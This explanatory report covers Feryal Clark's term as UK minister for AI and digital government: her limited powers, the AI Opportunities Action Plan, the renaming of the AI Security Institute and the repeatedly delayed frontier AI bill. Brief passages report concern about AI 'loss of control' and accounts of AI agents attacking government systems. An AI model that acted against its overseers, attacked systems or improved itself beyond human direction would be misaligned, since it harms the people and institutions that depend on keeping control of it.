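# Feryal Clark as UK Minister for AI and Digital Government, July 2024 to September 2025

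## What was Feryal Clark's job, and which decisions were hers?

Feryal Clark, a British Labour politician, was the United Kingdom's Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government, a junior ministerial post, from July 2024 to September 2025. She served in Keir Starmer's government under Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then in charge of AI policy. During her time in the post, the government published an AI Opportunities Action Plan, consulted on AI and copyright, and renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the state body that tests advanced AI models. It also repeatedly delayed the frontier AI bill, a promised law on the most powerful models. All four fell at least partly within Clark's brief, but it is harder to establish how much of any of them she decided. That depends first on what a minister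 of her rank can do.

### Career and appointment

Clark had scientific training but had never held a technology brief. She studied biomedical science, took a master's degree in bioinformatics and then worked in NHS pathology for six years, according to the Enfield Dispatch's *Feryal Clark MP named as junior minister*. She studied bioinformatics at the University of Exeter, according to her official biography on the government page *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*. She became a councillor in the London borough of Hackney in 2006 and rose to deputy mayor, responsible for health, social care, leisure and parks.

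Clark won the parliamentary seat of Enfield North in December 2019. According to the UK Parliament record of her posts, she was an opposition whip for a few months in 2021, then spent two years in Labour's shadow health team, and then held the crime reduction brief until the 2024 election. The listed role closest to technology policy was her membership, for about a week in early 2024, of the committee for a bill on investigatory powers, the law that governs state surveillance.

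Kyle, by contrast, had shadowed science and technology since late 2023. Civil Service World reported that the rest of his shadow team, Chi Onwurah, Chris Evans and Matt Rodda, received no ministerial posts, so Clark had not been on that team.

Clark's official biography and Parliament's record both give 9 July 2024 as her start date, and T-VINE's *Feryal Clark appointed junior minister* dates the announcement to late that evening. Some other accounts give 7 July. Parliament's record gives 7 September 2025 as the end of her term.

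### What a parliamentary under-secretary can and cannot do

A secretary of state runs a ministry and sits in cabinet. The junior ministers below them are ministers of state and, one rank lower, parliamentary under-secretaries. *Government ministers*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains that the secretary of state delegates responsibilities to both ranks. Ministers of state often get considerably more. Junior ministers answer questions in Parliament, steer bills through it, deal with correspondence and maintain relations with public bodies and outside organisations. The secretary of state remains ultimately accountable. Under collective responsibility, every minister must support the government's settled position or resign.

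In law, no decision at DSIT was Clark's alone. *The Ministerial Foothills* (Theakston, Gill and Atkins, 2012), a study of Labour's junior ministers between 1997 and 2010, notes that such ministers have no formal or legal powers of their own. Their influence in practice varies a great deal. Chris Mullin, a junior minister under Tony Blair, wrote in his diaries of an "utter lack of influence". Joyce Quin, who served in the same years, thought some junior posts had substance and a fair measure of independence. Another former minister told the researchers that Mullin had been a spectator by choice.

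Much of the difference depended on the secretary of state. Ed Balls left decisions to his junior ministers and asked them to talk to him about the difficult ones. Robin Cook, at the Foreign Office, also delegated, but when an issue in a junior minister's brief drew more media attention, he would take it over without discussing it. One interviewee said that officials bypass a junior minister if they suspect the secretary of state will overrule that minister. Theakston and colleagues spoke to only ten people, about governments that ended fourteen years before Clark took office, so their study is useful as a guide to what to look for but is not evidence about Kyle's team.

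In the Institute for Government's guide *Working in a ministerial team* (2023), Kitty Ussher, a former Treasury minister, says that as a junior minister "you've only got partial influence" and see only part of what is going on. The guide advises new junior ministers to pick a few priorities of their own and get the secretary of state's approval for them.

### The brief, and who held the neighbouring powers

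Clark's list was long for someone of the lowest ministerial rank. The Cabinet Office's *November 2024 List of Ministerial Responsibilities* (2024) and her official page give the same twelve items. Five concern AI directly:

- the AI Safety Institute
- AI regulation
- AI opportunities, meaning the use of AI for growth and in public services
- AI transparency and ethics
- a review of large-scale compute, the computing power that training and running large models requires

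Her other responsibilities were cyber security, digital public services, the "digital centre of government", digital identity policy, the Intellectual Property Office (the agency for patents, trade marks and copyright), the Copyright Tribunal, and the role of corporate minister for the department.

Her Conservative predecessor, Viscount Camrose, had also held AI and intellectual property, but CITMA's *Feryal Clark appointed Minister with responsibility for IP* (2024), a notice from the trade mark attorneys' professional body, called Clark's role "substantially wider". Part of the growth came from a reorganisation. UKAuthority, a public-sector technology news site, reported at the time that Labour had moved the Government Digital Service, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for the civil service, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. In June 2025,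 Starmer (2025) also transferred responsibility for government and public-sector cyber security to DSIT in *Machinery of Government*, a written statement to MPs. That responsibility went to the department and its digital service, and Clark's list of responsibilities included both cyber security and digital government.

Four other ministers shared the department with her, and three of them outranked her.

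| Minister | Rank | Responsibilities closest to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Kyle | Secretary of State | The whole department |
| Lord Vallance | Minister of State | Research funding, semiconductors, the Regulatory Innovation Office |
| Sir Chris Bryant | Minister of State, shared with the culture department | Data protection and the Data Bill; at the culture department, the creative industries |
| Feryal Clark | Parliamentary Under-Secretary | AISI, AI regulation and opportunities, compute review, digital government, intellectual property |
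| Baroness Jones of Whitchurch | Parliamentary Under-Secretary, shared with the business department | Online safety, National Data Library, technology investment, international strategy, national security and resilience |

Some AI questions were split between ministers, most clearly copyright. Clark was responsible for the Intellectual Property Office, while Bryant was responsible for the Data Bill and spoke for the creative industries, whose works AI companies wanted to copy. Jones was responsible for international strategy and national security, though AISI, which worked on both, was in Clark's brief. Kyle could take up any of these issues.

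Vallance and Jones sat in the House of Lords and spoke there for DSIT, on Clark's subjects as well as their own. Clark likewise spoke on their subjects in the Commons. On 18 December 2024 she replied for the government in a Commons debate on online suicide content, which Parallel Parliament's *Internet Service Providers and Suicide-related Content* (2024) reproduces. Online safety was Jones's subject, but Jones could not speak in the Commons. Clark's defence of a policy therefore does not prove that she was in charge of it.

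"AI opportunities" was formally Clark's responsibility, but Kyle appointed the person who wrote the government's main document on the subject, the Action Plan. In July 2024 he chose Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was not a minister, to lead the review that became the plan. Clifford led the review unpaid and later advised Starmer on AI.

### How far a written answer counts as evidence

Most of what Clark put on record about AI policy was in written answers, the published replies ministers give to MPs' written questions. It is usually a mistake to read these answers as her opinions, even though they are precise, dated and carry her name.

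The Civil Service blog's *Minding your Ps and Qs* (2021) describes how departments produce answers to written parliamentary questions. Policy officials draft much of the text, with help from analysts or lawyers where needed, usually within three to ten working days. The blog recommends preparing some lines in advance and balancing the department's key messages with what the MP wants to know. Ministers could not personally write many of the answers, because MPs asked over 300 written questions per sitting day, across all departments, in the Parliament of 2019 to 2021.

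A minister approves the answer, and that can matter. A Labour special adviser told Theakston and colleagues that a junior minister had signed off answers that led to bad publicity, and the secretary of state then had to step in. A minister can presumably send a draft back or sharpen it, but the published text does not show whether Clark did.

One early answer given in Clark's name describes only actions taken by Kyle, the Secretary of State. In July 2024 an MP asked which direct appointments, meaning people a minister picks personally for a public role, the Secretary of State had made. The reply of 9 September, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), reports that "the Secretary of State" had appointed Clifford and others.

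So a written answer from Clark is good evidence of what DSIT was willing to state in public on a given day. A series of answers is more useful, because a change of wording from one month to the next can reveal a change in policy before any announcement. The answers are weak evidence of what Clark privately thought, or of whether she won or lost an argument inside the department. Her speeches are a little more personal, but collective responsibility applies to them too. An account from someone who was present, or a document that records who took the decision, would be better evidence. Without one, it is safer to assume that Clark handled the work on her twelve items and that Kyle or Starmer made the major decisions.

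### What Labour inherited

The AI policy that Clark took over was almost entirely voluntary. In March 2023 the Conservative government had decided to let each sector's existing regulator oversee how AI is used in that sector, instead of passing a general AI law. For example, the medicines regulator deals with an AI system that reads scans, and the financial regulator deals with one that scores loan applicants. Ministers gave regulators five common principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, but no new powers to enforce them.

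The approach suits single-purpose products but works less well for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A handful of companies build these models, and customers use them in thousands of ways. No British regulator was responsible for checking them before release.

AISI partly filled that gap. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, launched it within DSIT in November 2023 from a taskforce he had set up earlier that year. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. No Act of Parliament had created AISI or given it powers, so ministers could close it or change its purpose on their own. It could not compel companies to hand over models, and developers gave it access voluntarily, on terms they negotiated.

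Sunak announced the institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several leading companies also agreed that governments should be able to test their models before and after release. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Neither summit set penalties for breaking these promises. Labour, which had said it would make some of these duties binding, took office two months after the Seoul summit.

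### Departure, and what became of the post

Clark lost her job in the reshuffle that began when Angela Rayner, the Deputy Prime Minister, resigned on 5 September 2025 over unpaid stamp duty. Half the cabinet moved or left, although Number 10 had been briefing that changes would be small and confined to the lower ranks (Institute for Government, 2025). The official list, *Ministerial appointments* (2025), includes Clark among those who "have left the Government" and gives no reason.

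Four of DSIT's five ministers left at the same time, so it is hard to treat Clark's exit as a judgement on her work. Kyle and Bryant moved to the business department, Jones left the government, and Vallance stayed and took a second post at the energy department. Clark and Jones did fare worse than their senior colleagues, who kept ministerial jobs. Liz Kendall became Secretary of State. For a short time nobody formally held the AI brief. Computer Weekly's *Liz Kendall appointed tech secretary* reported that Kanishka Narayan, an MP since 2024, had joined the department but had no confirmed portfolio.

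Narayan then took over AI as minister for AI and online safety. The new title added online safety, which Jones had handled, and dropped "digital government". The government's later version of *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government* lists Clark as the only person to have held the post under that title.

In July 2026, less than a year after Clark left, Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister and abolished DSIT, splitting her former brief across several ministries. AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. Digital identity and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged culture department, and science and innovation to the business department.

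The AI post rose in rank when Burnham made Narayan a minister of state, jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department. *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) records that he attends cabinet, and *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he is the first AI minister to do so. Kyle, Kendall and Vallance all left the government in the same reshuffle. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government thinks the new arrangement may leave the minister weaker than his rank suggests, because he works across two departments and neither houses the Government Digital Service, which by then included the Incubator for AI. Clark was two ranks below the cabinet, but she worked in a single department that housed both the Digital Service and the incubator.

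## What changed in early 2025, with the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the AI Security Institute's new name?

Two announcements in early 2025 set the direction of AI policy for the rest of Clark's term. In January the government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a plan for building and using more AI. In February it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and described its job in terms of national security and crime. Clark's brief covered both subjects, but Starmer and Kyle presented the plan, and Kyle alone announced the new name.

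### What the Action Plan asked for

Matt Clifford, the investor Kyle had chosen the previous July, made 50 recommendations in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published on 13 January 2025. He wanted the state to invest in computing, data and skills, to push AI into public services and businesses, and to make Britain "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with its own companies at the frontier. He called this an asymmetric bet. Britain would still gain from the investment if AI progress slowed, but if progress continued and Britain had no stake in it, people elsewhere would make the important decisions.

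Clifford recommended expanding the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and small companies, at least twentyfold by 2030. He expected the cost to rise much less than twentyfold, because he assumed that each pound would buy eight times more processing power by then.

Clifford gave no starting figure for the twentyfold increase. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published that July, set the baseline at 21 AI exaFLOPS (quintillion calculations per second) in 2025 and the target at 420 by 2030. Capacity in 2024 had been only 2 exaFLOPS, according to the infographic version of the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) update, so ministers picked the more demanding baseline. Even so, the roadmap predicts that demand for frontier computing will grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. A twentyfold expansion would help British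 researchers but would not let them keep up with the largest AI companies.

For private computing, Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones, areas where data centre developers would get faster planning approval and easier access to power. He suggested locating them in former industrial towns and running a pilot at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

His data proposals centred on the National Data Library, a planned service for opening up public-sector data. He wanted it to identify at least five valuable public datasets for AI researchers and commission new ones. He also proposed a copyright-cleared collection of British cultural material that the country could license abroad.

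Clifford wanted the government to keep funding and expanding AISI, and thought any law on frontier models should protect the trust it had built with developers. He recommended giving regulators money for AI expertise, running more "sandboxes" (supervised trials of products that existing rules might hold back), and making every regulator report each year on how it had enabled AI-driven growth. He suggested that a central body could license pilots that override regulators' rules if regulators stayed too cautious. None of these proposals would have given regulators new powers to enforce the five principles Labour had inherited.

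### What the government accepted

The UK government published its response to the plan, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the same day. It marked 47 recommendations "agree" and two "partially agree": the cultural dataset, and easier immigration for graduates of leading foreign universities. It gave no verdict on copyright law and pointed to a consultation it had already opened. *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, a briefing by the law firm Wiggin, gives the same count.

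When the government answered "Agree", the strength of its commitment varied widely. It gave six of the data recommendations the same answer, that DSIT "will explore how it will take forward this recommendation". Clifford wanted the government to require annual reports from all regulators. The government agreed, but promised only that ministries would request reports from regulators with significant AI work. It was more definite about Culham, where it planned a data centre starting at 100 megawatts and growing to 500, provided it could find a private partner.

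### What Clark did and said about the plan

On launch day Clark toured Dawn, one of the Research Resource's supercomputers, according to the University of Cambridge's *Minister for AI and Digital Government visits Cambridge* (2025). Kyle wrote the foreword to the plan, and Starmer wrote the foreword to the response. Kyle also set up an AI Opportunities Unit to track delivery, which reported to him even though "AI opportunities" was on Clark's list of responsibilities.

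Her later statements on the plan are mostly written answers, and the one on progress overstated it. In *Artificial Intelligence* on 12 June, Clark (2025) told an MP that the government had "accepted all 50 recommendations", but it had fully agreed to only 47. The progress she listed consisted of first steps: the first meeting of an AI Energy Council, an agreement with the AI company Anthropic and the opening of applications for Growth Zones. She also said that bringing the Research Resource online, including Dawn and the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol, was expected to increase the country's AI computing capacity twentyfold. She seems to have combined two separate increases, since official figures show a tenfold rise between 2024 and 2025, with the twentyfold expansion still to come.

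In July an MP asked what Kyle had discussed with cabinet colleagues about Clifford's recommendation on annual reports. Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered on 14 July that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", by existing expert regulators, and that departments were giving those regulators direction and support. She did not mention the reports. She attributed this position to the Action Plan, where the phrase "point of use" does not appear, although Clifford did take the system of sector regulators as his starting point. The Conservatives had adopted the same position in 2023.

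The fullest statement in her name on public understanding of AI is a letter of 28 August 2025. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI, had written to the government on behalf of 70 academics, campaigners and community members, asking it to prioritise "critical AI literacy" for every citizen. Clark (2025) agreed that being ready for AI "requires more than technical training" and that public trust depends on sustained engagement. But most of the programmes she cited train people for work: £187 million for digital skills and AI education, the Spärck scholarships for AI students, and conversion courses. She apologised for the delay and passed the group's request for a meeting to officials, but within ten days she had left office.

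### The digital-government half of the brief

The government set out its plans for digital public services on 21 January 2025. The written statement to MPs, the UK Parliament's *The State of Digital Government and Blueprint for Modern Digital Government* (2025), put the cost of failing to adopt new technology at £45 billion a year. It reported that 47% of central government services still relied on phone calls, paper forms or other non-digital methods, and that the driver licensing agency handled 45,000 letters a day. The six-point blueprint included joined-up services, a unit to build and deploy AI in the public sector, and changes to how departments fund and buy technology.

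DSIT put one organisation in charge of delivery. It merged the three digital units that had come from the Cabinet Office with the Geospatial Commission and part of a responsible technology unit, and kept the name Government Digital Service for the merged organisation. Clark explained the new service to the trade press, including in UKAuthority's *Interview with Feryal Clark, Minister for AI and Digital Government*.

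### What the plan had delivered by late 2026

The latest official progress report dates from January 2026, four months after Clark left. In it, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) update, ministers counted 38 of the 50 actions as met. They were counting the government's own commitments, however, and many of those had been to "explore" or "scope" something. The more concrete results were these:

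- Isambard-AI opened in July 2025.
- The government designated five Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, the North East, Lanarkshire, and North and South Wales, and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs.
- AI tools assisted with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans.
- A Sovereign AI Unit, Clifford's vehicle for backing British companies, had up to £500 million to spend.

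The government made slower progress on regulation. Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026), another law firm's reading of the same report, found that the government had met only half of the recommendations in that area and gave the plan as a whole "a solid C". A year after agreeing to annual reports from regulators, the UK government still described them as something yet to come.

The Growth Zone figures need the most caution. In September 2025 the government said the North East zone could attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that DSIT, answering a freedom of information request from the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption, described this as an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Ten large data centres there had already received planning permission six months before the announcement, and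 nobody was planning more. EuropeanPowell, a pseudonymous blogger, advised on the group's research. *UK AI data centre investments* (2026), from the trade magazine Capacity, reports that the Guardian separately found "phantom investments" across the data centre industry.

Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, published in October 2026, is mainly about who had access to ministers. Between July 2024 and June 2026, 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, both after choosing their areas as zones, and no environmental organisations. The government held no national consultation on the policy. Spotlight on Corruption wants a pause on new data centres, so it is not neutral, but ministers could dispute these counts if they were wrong. The counts cover Clark's whole term but combine all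 ministers' meetings, so they don't show whom she met.

Clifford's largest ambition looks furthest from success. In October 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, warned that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*), or an AI taker, in Clifford's terms.

### Why Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute

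Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* notes that this was three days after an international AI summit in Paris. At the summit, Britain and the United States had refused to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that about 60 countries, including France, China and India, supported. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The renaming was consistent with the complaint about national security, though the timing alone does not show that one decision led to the other.

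Kyle explained the new name on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". He meant the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He had set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers release them openly. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other DSIT programmes would handle.

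The institute's remit still included an important problem that researchers call loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Citing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He told Onwurah that the country must not ignore loss of control.

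Kyle wrote in the first person throughout the letter, saying he had "instructed" the institute and "launched" the team. AISI was on Clark's list of responsibilities, but Kyle did not describe her as having any part in the decision.

### Did the new name narrow the institute's work?

Ministers were inconsistent about whether anything had changed. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day as the letter, Kyle (2025) said the new name better described priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to accept on bias, because when the Conservatives set up the institute in November 2023, their plans for testing models included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, alongside dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Kyle was ruling out bias as a focus, although the institute had originally expected to study it.

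Outside observers disagreed about the direction of the change. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), a regulatory news report, described a broader role, because the institute would now also look at fraud and child sexual abuse. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* to the closer partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it took as a sign of growing interest in military uses of frontier AI. It argued that such systems have cyber weaknesses that can themselves threaten national security. It therefore worried that an institute created to examine AI's dangers might help spread the technology into defence.

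AISI's record over the following year favours the government in the argument over loss of control. By January 2026 the institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models, according to the UK government's progress report. It was running the Alignment Project, an international research programme on making AI systems act as people intend. It had also published a study in the journal *Science* on how AI persuades people, a subject well outside weapons and hacking. The report's list of achievements includes nothing on bias or discrimination, which supports the critics on that point. However, the government chose the achievements, and the list does not show how the institute divided its staff or money between subjects.

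AISI's funding did not shrink. Ministers gave it £240 million in the 2025 spending review, and HM Treasury announced another £120 million in October 2026 in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). By then ministers were again using both "safety" and "security". In the same announcement, Kanishka Narayan, Clark's successor, spoke of leading the world in "AI safety and security".

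Clark gave her clearest description of the renamed institute on 10 July 2025, when an MP asked how its remit differed from that of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, Clark (2025) replied that AISI existed to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" and to develop ways of reducing them. The Turing Institute did research, contributed to training and informed public debate. Her description of AISI was broader than Kyle's because it was not limited to security risks. The MP had reason to ask about the difference because, as Clark noted, the Secretary of State had proposed moving the Turing Institute towards national security and defence as well. She called the two bodies' work complementary and left the details of the change to the Turing Institute, which is independent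 of government.

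## What happened to the promised law on the most powerful AI models, and what did Clark tell Parliament?

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising to turn some of the voluntary arrangements for frontier AI into law. For almost a year Clark told MPs that the law was coming. The government never published a text, and in December 2026 a cabinet minister publicly rejected the idea.

### The manifesto pledge and the King's Speech

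The Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in half a sentence of *Kickstart economic growth*, the economy chapter of its 2024 manifesto. In the other half, it promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes.

Kyle had given more detail in opposition. He told BBC News that Labour would impose a "statutory code" requiring AI developers to share their safety test data with the government and AISI, according to *King's Speech* (2024), an article on the British technology news site UKTN. The day after the election, the AI newsletter Transformer reported that he had also promised AISI "a statutory footing", meaning that an Act of Parliament would establish it in law and set out its powers.

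The government was more cautious on 17 July, when the King read out its plans for the new session of Parliament. According to *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The official text names a bill in brackets after the preceding promise, on employment rights, but names none for AI. The speech covered more than 35 bills but did not propose a specific law on AI, as Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) pointed out.

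### What the bill would have required

The bill would have required companies to give AISI their models for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. This went further than the code Kyle had described in opposition, because AISI could run its own tests instead of relying on data from tests the companies had chosen to run. AISI was already running its own tests, but only when developers agreed.

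The bill was also narrow. According to Tech Monitor, a business technology site, the original plan focused on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The bill would have affected a few companies, most of them American, and left the rest of the economy to existing sector regulators.

### What Clark told MPs

Clark's written answers are the best dated record of the government's public position on the bill. The table compares what she told MPs on three points.

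| Date of answer | Who would be bound | Public consultation | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2024 | "A handful of companies" developing the most powerful systems | Before legislation | Not mentioned |
| 14 October 2024 | Companies developing the most powerful systems | "Shortly" | The law would strengthen its role |
| 19 November 2024 | "The handful of companies" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
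| 15 January 2025 | "The handful of companies" | Not mentioned | The law would put it on a "permanent footing" |
| 31 March 2025 | Not stated | "In due course" | The government would support and grow it |
| 8 July 2025 | Not stated, but the law would meet the manifesto commitment | Not mentioned | Its existing research and testing |
| 18 July 2025 | No law mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

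Clark's first answer was firmer than the King's Speech eight days earlier. She cited the speech but wrote "we will establish", where the King had said the government would "seek to establish". She also restored the manifesto's phrase "handful of companies", which the speech had left out.

Hersey (2024), in *UK consultation on AI legislation will kick off 'shortly,' minister says*, thought Clark appeared to be stepping back from a statutory footing for AISI, because her October answer promised only to strengthen its role. In January, Clark told an MP that the proposals would put the institute on a "permanent footing". She was describing what new legislation would do, so she probably meant much the same as Kyle's original promise.

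From March, MPs asked more pointed questions and Clark's replies became less specific. One MP asked about giving AISI regulatory powers, including oversight of frontier models, safety testing and enforcement. Clark took no position on the idea, replying that the government was still refining its proposals and was committed to "supporting and growing" the institute. In October she had promised a consultation "shortly", but it had still not opened.

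At the end of June another MP asked whether the government would make companies test their models before release. Clark answered on 8 July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" and described the testing AISI was already doing. She did not say whether the law would make testing compulsory, though this had been the main reported feature of the bill.

### Did the promise fade?

Clark's answers don't seem to have weakened steadily over time. Her promise on AISI was stronger in January 2025 than in October 2024, and her statement on 8 July that legislation would come was at least as firm as the one in March, when she had called it an "ambition". On 18 July, though, she answered a question about statutory powers for AISI without mentioning either the institute or a bill.

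Clark's answer of 18 July is also weaker evidence than it appears. On the same day she gave a second MP an identical reply to a question about whether to regulate AI at the point of use or during development. The reply, that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, answers that question but barely addresses the first MP's. Officials most likely used a standard paragraph for both. The wording also does not rule out a frontier law, because a rule for "most AI systems" can have exceptions.

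The government kept promising a law but told Parliament less and less about its contents. After January, none of the answers in the table repeats the promise of binding requirements or specifies which companies would face them. After March, none mentions a consultation. The stated purpose also changed. In 2024 Clark said the law would ensure "the safe development of AI models", but by 2025 she said it would "safely realise" AI's benefits or potential.

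An exchange in the Commons on 25 June 2025 suggests the reason was that the government still had nothing ready to introduce, almost a year after the King's Speech. Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative MP, asked when ministers would bring forward proposals on AI. Bryant, answering for the department, said they would do so "as soon as we have legislative proposals". When a Liberal Democrat asked him to support an international AI safety agency based in Britain, he said it was one of the things ministers were considering.

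### Why ministers delayed the bill

The first reported delay came in February 2025. Ministers put the bill back to the summer at the earliest because they feared a backlash from Donald Trump's new administration, according to Computing. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* attributes the report to anonymous Labour sources who spoke to the Guardian. Those sources may have had their own reasons for talking, but their account fits public events that month. US Vice-President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" in his speech at the Paris AI summit, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration.

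Clark never gave this explanation in the answers above. By March the press had been reporting it for a month, but she said that the government was refining its proposals, which may also have been true.

In June, Kyle delayed the bill by at least another year. He planned to introduce a broader bill covering both safety and copyright in the next session of Parliament, according to Tech Monitor, which also credits the Guardian. Copyright was added because the government was in a bitter dispute with the creative industries over the use of their work to train AI. Lewis Silkin (2025) told clients in July that the next King's Speech was likely in May 2026, so they should not expect British AI legislation "any time soon".

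Combining the two subjects was politically attractive because ministers could point to the future bill whenever either one came up. It also meant that a fairly short bill aimed at a few developers now had to wait for a settlement between AI companies and writers, musicians and film-makers. Clark's answer of 8 July came after this second delay but did not mention it, and promised legislation without giving a date. The European Union's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August.

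### Clark on the risks of AI

Clark gave her main written statement on the dangers of AI on 24 July 2025, six weeks before she left office. An MP had asked what the government was doing to make people more aware of the dangers. She replied that ministers were "hugely optimistic" about AI but that advanced systems "could lead to serious security risks", and pointed to two government documents and AISI.

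The first document was the National Security Strategy, published that June. It has three aims for AI: building national capacity, speeding up adoption in important sectors, and understanding the risks to national security. The second, the Chronic Risk Analysis, deals with slower and longer-term problems. Clark summarised it as warning that AI might advance faster than safety measures, be misused, and disrupt society and the economy.

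She also listed "establishing" AISI among the government's steps, although the Conservatives had set it up. The MP had asked about a campaign to inform the public, but none of the three steps was such a campaign. Kyle had told a Commons committee in February that the country must not ignore loss of control, but Clark did not mention it or the promised law.

Clark described risk in much the same way in her other answers. On 8 July she wrote that the most advanced systems bring "new and amplified risks" as well as huge opportunities. In January she had presented safety and trust as conditions for benefiting from AI. This was the department's position, and little in these answers seems particular to her.

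### What became of the bill after Clark left

The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, called AI legislation "conspicuously absent". Ministers had instead spread AI measures across other bills. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, points for example to a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies try out new products, including AI, under supervision, and a Police Reform Bill with rules on facial recognition. Neither bill would place safety duties on the companies that build frontier models.

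Burnham became Prime Minister two months later, and the pressure to legislate grew that autumn. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, links this pressure to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly, and to reports that AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada.

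Narayan, the AI minister, gave different signals within three weeks:

- On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".
- At the Labour conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese reports. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities, because it lacked the data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal.
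- On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but added that the government would not look to law alone.

The conference argument was weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the legal position. A developer that trains on unlicensed work may face a civil claim from the owners, but that is not a ban on training. Even a ban would not affect models that companies build abroad and sell in Britain, and the promised law would have mattered most for those models.

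A few days after the October speech, the government proposed something close to part of the original bill. It tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals mainly with essential services such as energy and water. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece opposing the clause, says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and sanction those that refused. The clause could cover a developer if, for instance, an energy company relied on its model. That would be narrower than the 2024 pledge, which applied to developers of powerful models, whoever used them.

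On 30 November, Burnham warned a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, sets out his promise to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, including independent checks on how developers manage risk. He also promised to pass the cyber bill, but the announcement's summary of the bill does not include powers to inspect AI developers. For now, he asked companies to be open and work with AISI. A separate frontier law would have to wait for international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

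On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, went further, telling the BBC that a British law could leave the country without access to the newest models. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Labour's original bill would reportedly have created a similar duty.

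### Should Britain have waited?

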